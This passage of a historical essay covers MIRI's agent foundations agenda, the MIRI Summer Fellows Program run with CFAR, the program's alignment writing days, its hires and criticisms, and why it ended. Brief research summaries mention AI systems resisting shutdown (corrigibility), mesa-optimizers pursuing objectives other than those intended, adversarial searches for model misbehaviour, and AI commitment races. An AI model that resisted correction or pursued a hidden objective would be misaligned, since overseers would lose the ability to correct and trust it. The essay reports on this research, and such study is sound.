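*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this part of the agenda one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The fullest criticism from the years of the program came from Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that a mistake in designing advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would prevent such mistakes.

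His main reason was that he knew of no case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. AIXI had existed for well over a decade, and at most it had inspired a few researchers. Dewey expected the theory to be even harder to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble the machine learning of the day. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and they mostly thought the work had little potential to reduce risk. Because of these doubts, he gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI once it matured.

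He halved that to 10% because he thought a better option was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still thought a 10% chance was worth some funding, since few others would pay for the work.

Soares replied that MIRI did not expect every line of an advanced system's code to be provably safe. He worried about early design choices that look small but turn out to be very hard to undo, like the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He thought AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He considered Bayes, Turing and Shannon better precedents, because engineers learned from their theories which tools to use and how to recognise progress. Soares wrote that MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about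 the world will face it, and people will need to understand how the system handles it.

The decision theorist Wei Dai added that the alternative might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Paul Christiano, its main author, answered that his proposal was concrete enough to criticise, and that MIRI's approach would have many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems much like those of machine learning.

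Soares's examples are evidence that theory can guide engineering, but not that this particular theory will. Dewey's case has grown stronger since, because the most capable AI systems are trained neural networks, where he thought the work was least likely to apply. A theory of agents might still explain what such networks learn to do, but so far that is mostly a hope.

### Where the problems stand

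MIRI has given up most of this work. In its 2024 strategy update, it repeated Soares's December 2020 verdict that a separate research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, but in its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separately funded group, but decided against both.

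MIRI now works mainly on policy and public communication. According to a copy of its research page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, its focus is trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI models. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo on China's willingness to take part in international AI governance.

Logical uncertainty is the closest to solved of the four problems. Logical induction gives a precise standard and a proof that a program can meet it, but no practical method. Vingean reflection has partial results, such as Fallenstein and Kumar's chain and the self-trust of logical inductors. The five-and-ten problem is easy to patch in any one program, but there is still no accepted general theory of logical counterfactuals.

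In August 2026, commenters on *What just happened?*, a LessWrong retrospective of AI alignment, were still arguing about whether such a theory is possible. One doubted that intelligence is simple enough to be described by anything like the laws of physics. Another replied that physics also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and a third said that hardly anyone had seriously tried. One of the field's early contributors called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but saw little connection between it and the AI systems now in development.

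Corrigibility has the clearest practical use, since people still need to be able to correct and switch off AI systems. It remains unsolved, and researchers disagree about how promising it is. In the *AI Corrigibility Debate* of 2025, Max Harms of MIRI and Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow there, agreed that alignment is extremely hard and probably unsolvable in a short time. Harms was working on corrigibility as a more achievable target, while Gillen doubted it would be any easier. Others are looking for kinds of preferences, outside the usual theory of utility, that would give a system no reason to resist shutdown. Even if such preferences are possible in theory, it may be hard to train a system to have them.

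## Research days, results and the end of the program

The organisers advertised "multiple days of actual hands-on research" in *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019), with fellows and MIRI staff working together on open questions. CFAR's summary of the 2019 run is the fullest description of how fellows spent their time. Over 14 days, they attempted research directly, practised double crux and other techniques, and heard Paul Christiano and the mathematician Andrew Critch talk about their research agendas. For part of the time, they practised letting their own tastes, interests and confusions decide what they worked on.

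Neither organisation mentions assigned mentors, and no fellow seems to have published an account of the daily routine. Evan Hubinger, who attended in 2018, describes the program only as a place where people could gather for part of the summer and try to do research. It is therefore unclear how much time a typical fellow spent with a MIRI researcher.

### The writing days

Near the end of the last two programs, everyone present spent a day writing posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a research site connected to LessWrong. CFAR described this as practice in using a blog to develop research ideas. The first writing day, on July 10, 2018, produced 28 posts. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collected them a year later.

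Ben Pace also helped organise the second day, August 22, 2019, and in *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1* he counted 34 posts in under 24 hours. His later collection, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019), has 32, not counting his announcement of the event. It omits at least one post, John Wentworth's "Embedded Agency via Abstraction", which MIRI listed among the day's highlights.

Fellows did not write all of these posts. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI each wrote one of the 2018 posts. In the 2019 collection, Garrabrant wrote two, Demski and Matthew Graves wrote one each, and Pace posted a question with Carl Shulman. Fellows and other guests wrote the remaining 27.

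Forum readers vote on posts. The two highest scores from 2018 went to Garrabrant and Demski, but the two highest from 2019 were both for posts by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was not on MIRI's staff. The votes have built up over years, so they partly reflect what readers later came to think of the writers.

The 2018 titles fit the crash courses MIRI had advertised. Three contain the word "counterfactuals", and another post is about logical uncertainty and decision theory. A few of the 2019 posts better show what people could do in a day.

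Kokotajlo's most popular post is about commitment races, a problem in bargaining. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, even before thinking it through, and if both do, they crash. Kokotajlo worried that advanced AI systems would have the same incentive and might bind themselves to disastrous policies early on.

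**Markets and logical induction.** Garrabrant and colleagues had shown how to build a logical inductor from a market of traders. Wentworth proved a converse, that for any logical inductor, some market of traders produces exactly the same prices. Researchers can therefore picture any logical inductor as a market without losing generality.

Hubinger's post on corrigibility builds on a proposal by Christiano, who had argued that developers need to rule out certain behaviour even on inputs that almost never occur. In this proposal, one part of the system would search for inputs that make the trained model misbehave. Developers first need to define acceptable behaviour for this search. Hubinger suggested looking for a property that is easy enough to train and that an overseer with AI assistance can check, and he considered two versions of corrigibility as candidates. When Pace summarised the post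 in *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2*, he mixed up Hubinger's conditions with Christiano's, and Hubinger corrected him in the comments.

In one post, an attendee writing as jaek worked through doubts about the decision theories popular in AI alignment. Near the end, jaek suddenly saw why people in the field favour them, and admitted to not having properly engaged with the premises of the thought experiment. jaek acknowledged that the post had by then lost most of its purpose. Pace liked it anyway, because it showed someone independently realizing that academic decision theorists mostly ask how a person should choose, while alignment researchers ask what to write into an AI system's code.

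Other posts were openly unfinished, since a day is seldom enough to find out whether an idea works. Donald Hobson published the first part of a method for defining logical counterfactuals, the missing piece in the five-and-ten problem. When a reader asked what the new formalism was for, he answered that he had not yet finished the part that would use it.

### Risks from Learned Optimization

The best-known research to come out of the program is probably *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. Hubinger described its origins in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. MIRI staff had met him at a conference and invited him to do a programming internship, and he attended the summer program during it. There he heard people discussing "optimization daemons", their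 name for a problem that can arise when developers train a model toward one goal and it ends up pursuing another. He and several others at the program looked into the problem and wrote the paper. One of them, Vladimir Mikulik, also wrote a post on the 2018 writing day.

The paper's main idea is that training can produce a model that is itself an optimizer, which searches through possible actions for those that best serve some objective. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. Training selects models for how well they perform on the training examples, so it does not guarantee that the model's own objective matches the one the developers intended. Say a developer trains a model to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green sign. A model that looks for green signs will do perfectly in training but can fail in a maze where the sign is elsewhere. Hubinger calls the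 problem of matching the model's objective to the training objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that would be good to pursue.

Hubinger was already at MIRI, and people there were already talking about the problem, so neither his recruitment nor the original idea came from the program. It did give him collaborators and time. The paper led to an internship with Christiano at OpenAI, after which Hubinger returned to MIRI as a full-time researcher.

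The subject was fairly different from those of MIRI's crash courses. Hubinger studies how to align systems built with current machine learning methods. He says his views are quite different from those of many people at MIRI, although many of them agree that inner alignment is the main obstacle. His case is some evidence that the free research time mattered at least as much as the classes.

### Who was hired

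In 2016, MIRI said that the first summer program had "resulted in multiple new hires for us". Elsewhere, MIRI was more cautious about what the program contributed. In his review of 2015, Malo Bourgon named two people, Scott Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, and credited their job offers to the program together with six summer workshops that MIRI hosted. He did not specify which events either man attended. In its September newsletter, MIRI (2015) credited the same two hires to its fundraiser and "summer workshop series", and did not mention the fellows program.

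The program may have helped MIRI decide to hire Garrabrant, but MIRI had other chances to see his work. At MIRI's first workshop of 2015, he proposed a conjecture about counterfactuals that another researcher later disproved, and he worked as a research associate before joining full time that December. He went on to be the first author of "Logical Induction", so even a small contribution to his hiring would have been valuable to MIRI.

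Bárász is harder to count as a hire. According to the newsletter, he would join later in 2015, but by the annual review he planned to join "at a future date".

MIRI hired three other full-time researchers in 2015. Patrick LaVictoire started in March, months before the program. Jessica Taylor started in August and Critch in September, but Bourgon does not link either hire to the program, and MIRI would have known Critch anyway because he was a cofounder of CFAR.

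MIRI did not publish a list of hires from the later runs, but there is some evidence that the program's participants overlapped with MIRI's interns. In August 2018, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley held a weekend workshop for its own research interns and MIRI's. CHAI (2018) lists Hubinger, Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen among the MIRI participants, and all three had written posts on that year's writing day. Hubinger's internship came before the program. For the other two, the list doesn't show whether the program led to the internship or the other way round.

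### "Our least stable people"

The most serious criticism of the program came from Anna Salamon, CFAR's cofounder. She made it in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, a LessWrong thread where CFAR staff answered questions from December 20, 2019 until about January 2. Asked why so many of CFAR's early employees had left, Salamon wrote that the summer program had had "some great impacts in terms of research staff", but that "most of our least stable people" had also come out of it. She expected CFAR to try replacing it that year with repeated shorter workshops.

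Her explanation was that people try out new ways of thinking at a workshop, and afterward need ordinary work and ordinary days to find out which changes are good for them. She thought a four-day workshop was often helpful, but that weeks or months in that environment could harm people. She had not expected this when CFAR began, and she thought it applied to CFAR's staff as well as to fellows.

Salamon gave no numbers or cases, and a reader who asked for examples did not get any in that thread. It is also unclear whether "our" people meant staff or the wider community. Her explanation is plausible, but selection could also be the cause. The program attracted people who were very worried about AI and willing to put the rest of their lives aside for two or three weeks, and some of them may have been struggling already. In 2025 she wrote that she had harmed some people in conversations about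 their inner conflicts, mostly outside the ordinary workshops. She thought many of them had a strong need to matter to AI safety, which might have caused them trouble without her. If selection was the main cause, shorter workshops would help less than she hoped.

Salamon wrote in the comments on CFAR's 2025 announcement of new workshops that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or more. She knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after an event. The first was at an early workshop. The second, in about 2018, seemed to follow the use of cannabis that the person got from another participant. She also knew of one episode in someone who had been accepted but had not yet attended.

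These figures do not establish what happened at the summer program. Salamon did not say whether either episode occurred there, and she could count only the cases she had heard about. A person can also be unstable for years without having a psychotic episode.

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, was much harsher in the same comments. He wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the new workshops. He thought some staff had agendas they often did not disclose, so a participant's interests could come second, third or lower. He believed more than 95% of participants had no problem with this, and said he could not be more specific about the rest. Salamon disagreed. She said she had always felt a duty of care, and that when she hoped to recruit a participant for AI safety work, she generally told them so.

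### Was CFAR a recruiting channel for MIRI?

In an online discussion in October 2021, somebody suggested that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. A former staff member instead said that from 2015 to 2018, most of CFAR's effort went into things other than recruiting for MIRI. During that time, its staff looked out for promising people at ordinary workshops, and it ran a few programs, such as the MSFP, specifically to steer people toward MIRI. After 2018, he said, AIRCS gradually became one of CFAR's most important activities.

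They were disagreeing about CFAR as a whole, and neither disputed that the summer program was for recruiting. This is compatible with MIRI's own description, which made recruitment secondary to teaching, since teaching people its research problems was also a way to find out who could work on them. CFAR also had a financial reason to recruit. In its 2025 fundraising post, CFAR says that most of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way.

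AIRCS was more explicitly a recruiting program. Its five-day workshops were open to computer scientists with no previous interest in AI safety, and they ran several times a year, so MIRI could meet new candidates far more often than at the MSFP. By August 2019, eight AIRCS attendees had found full-time jobs in AI safety, and about half of them told CFAR that the workshops had played a substantial part.

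About a quarter of the AIRCS workshop was Circling, a practice in which people talk about what they are feeling toward each other in the moment. One staff member said it could feel callous to spend days in personal conversation with a participant and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting not to select them. But he said he knew of no case where staff had treated anyone badly, and that they were open about the recruiting on the website.

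In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur, a participant from France, describes how he failed to get a job at MIRI. He did a two-day trial project and was surprised to be paid for it, earning more in two hours than a French doctoral student earns in a day. His recruiter replied that he had done well on the project and that paying for trial work was good practice.

MSFP fellows had a similar reason to feel assessed as AIRCS participants did, and they stayed about three times as long. But the AIRCS accounts are not direct evidence of how MIRI's staff judged the fellows.

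### Why the program stopped

Neither organisation seems to have announced the end of the program, which ended for overlapping reasons. Salamon's plan to replace it dates from around the turn of 2020, before the pandemic stopped any workshops. So the 2019 run might well have been the last in its old form even without the pandemic.

The pandemic then made any residential program impossible. In the July 2020 interview, Hubinger said he thought the program wasn't happening because of the pandemic, and he hoped it would return soon. In *How is it going with CFAR*, a staff member wrote that CFAR was taking a sabbatical, part of which it had already planned, and was considering online workshops or mentoring by video.

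By the time people could meet again, MIRI no longer needed the recruits. It had paid the direct expenses of AIRCS and lent researchers to help run it because it was hiring for particular research programs. In October 2021 Salamon said those programs were over, and that this was the main reason AIRCS had not restarted once vaccines were available. She was speaking only about AIRCS, but the same reason very likely applies to the MSFP, since the two programs had the same sponsor and much the same purpose.

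Salamon had also changed her mind about CFAR. In 2020 she had what she calls "something of an existential crisis" over how she had been organising and recruiting people. CFAR (2025) says that it "declared narrative bankruptcy" after about 60 workshops. CFAR might not have wanted to run the program again even with a willing sponsor.

### What CFAR and MIRI run now

CFAR's new workshops again last four and a half days and have about 25 participants. The staff now work part time because Salamon thinks teaching workshops full time was unhealthy for them. CFAR advises people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis that they should probably not attend, or should at least ask their psychiatrist first. It tells everyone to leave recreational drugs at home.

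It also says that it no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety work, so participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending mainly on income. The MSFP was free to fellows because MIRI wanted to find researchers.

MIRI ran a new fellowship in 2026, this time in technical governance, which includes questions such as how countries could verify an agreement to halt AI development. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, described an eight-week program with a stipend of $1,200 a week. Fellows would spend the first week in Berkeley, where they would choose a project from the team's list or design their own, then work on it remotely for seven weeks with the team's guidance. One suggested project was to identify which hardware signals best show that someone is training an AI model on monitored chips. Another was to study how earlier arms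 control talks had built trust between hostile countries.

The announcement lists finding full-time staff as one of the main goals. Fellows had much longer to finish a piece of work than at the MSFP, and most could do it from home.

After that summer's fellowship, MIRI published *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* (2026), which contains the reading lists and research advice it had prepared for the fellows. It did so partly because it had no plans to run another fellowship in the near future.
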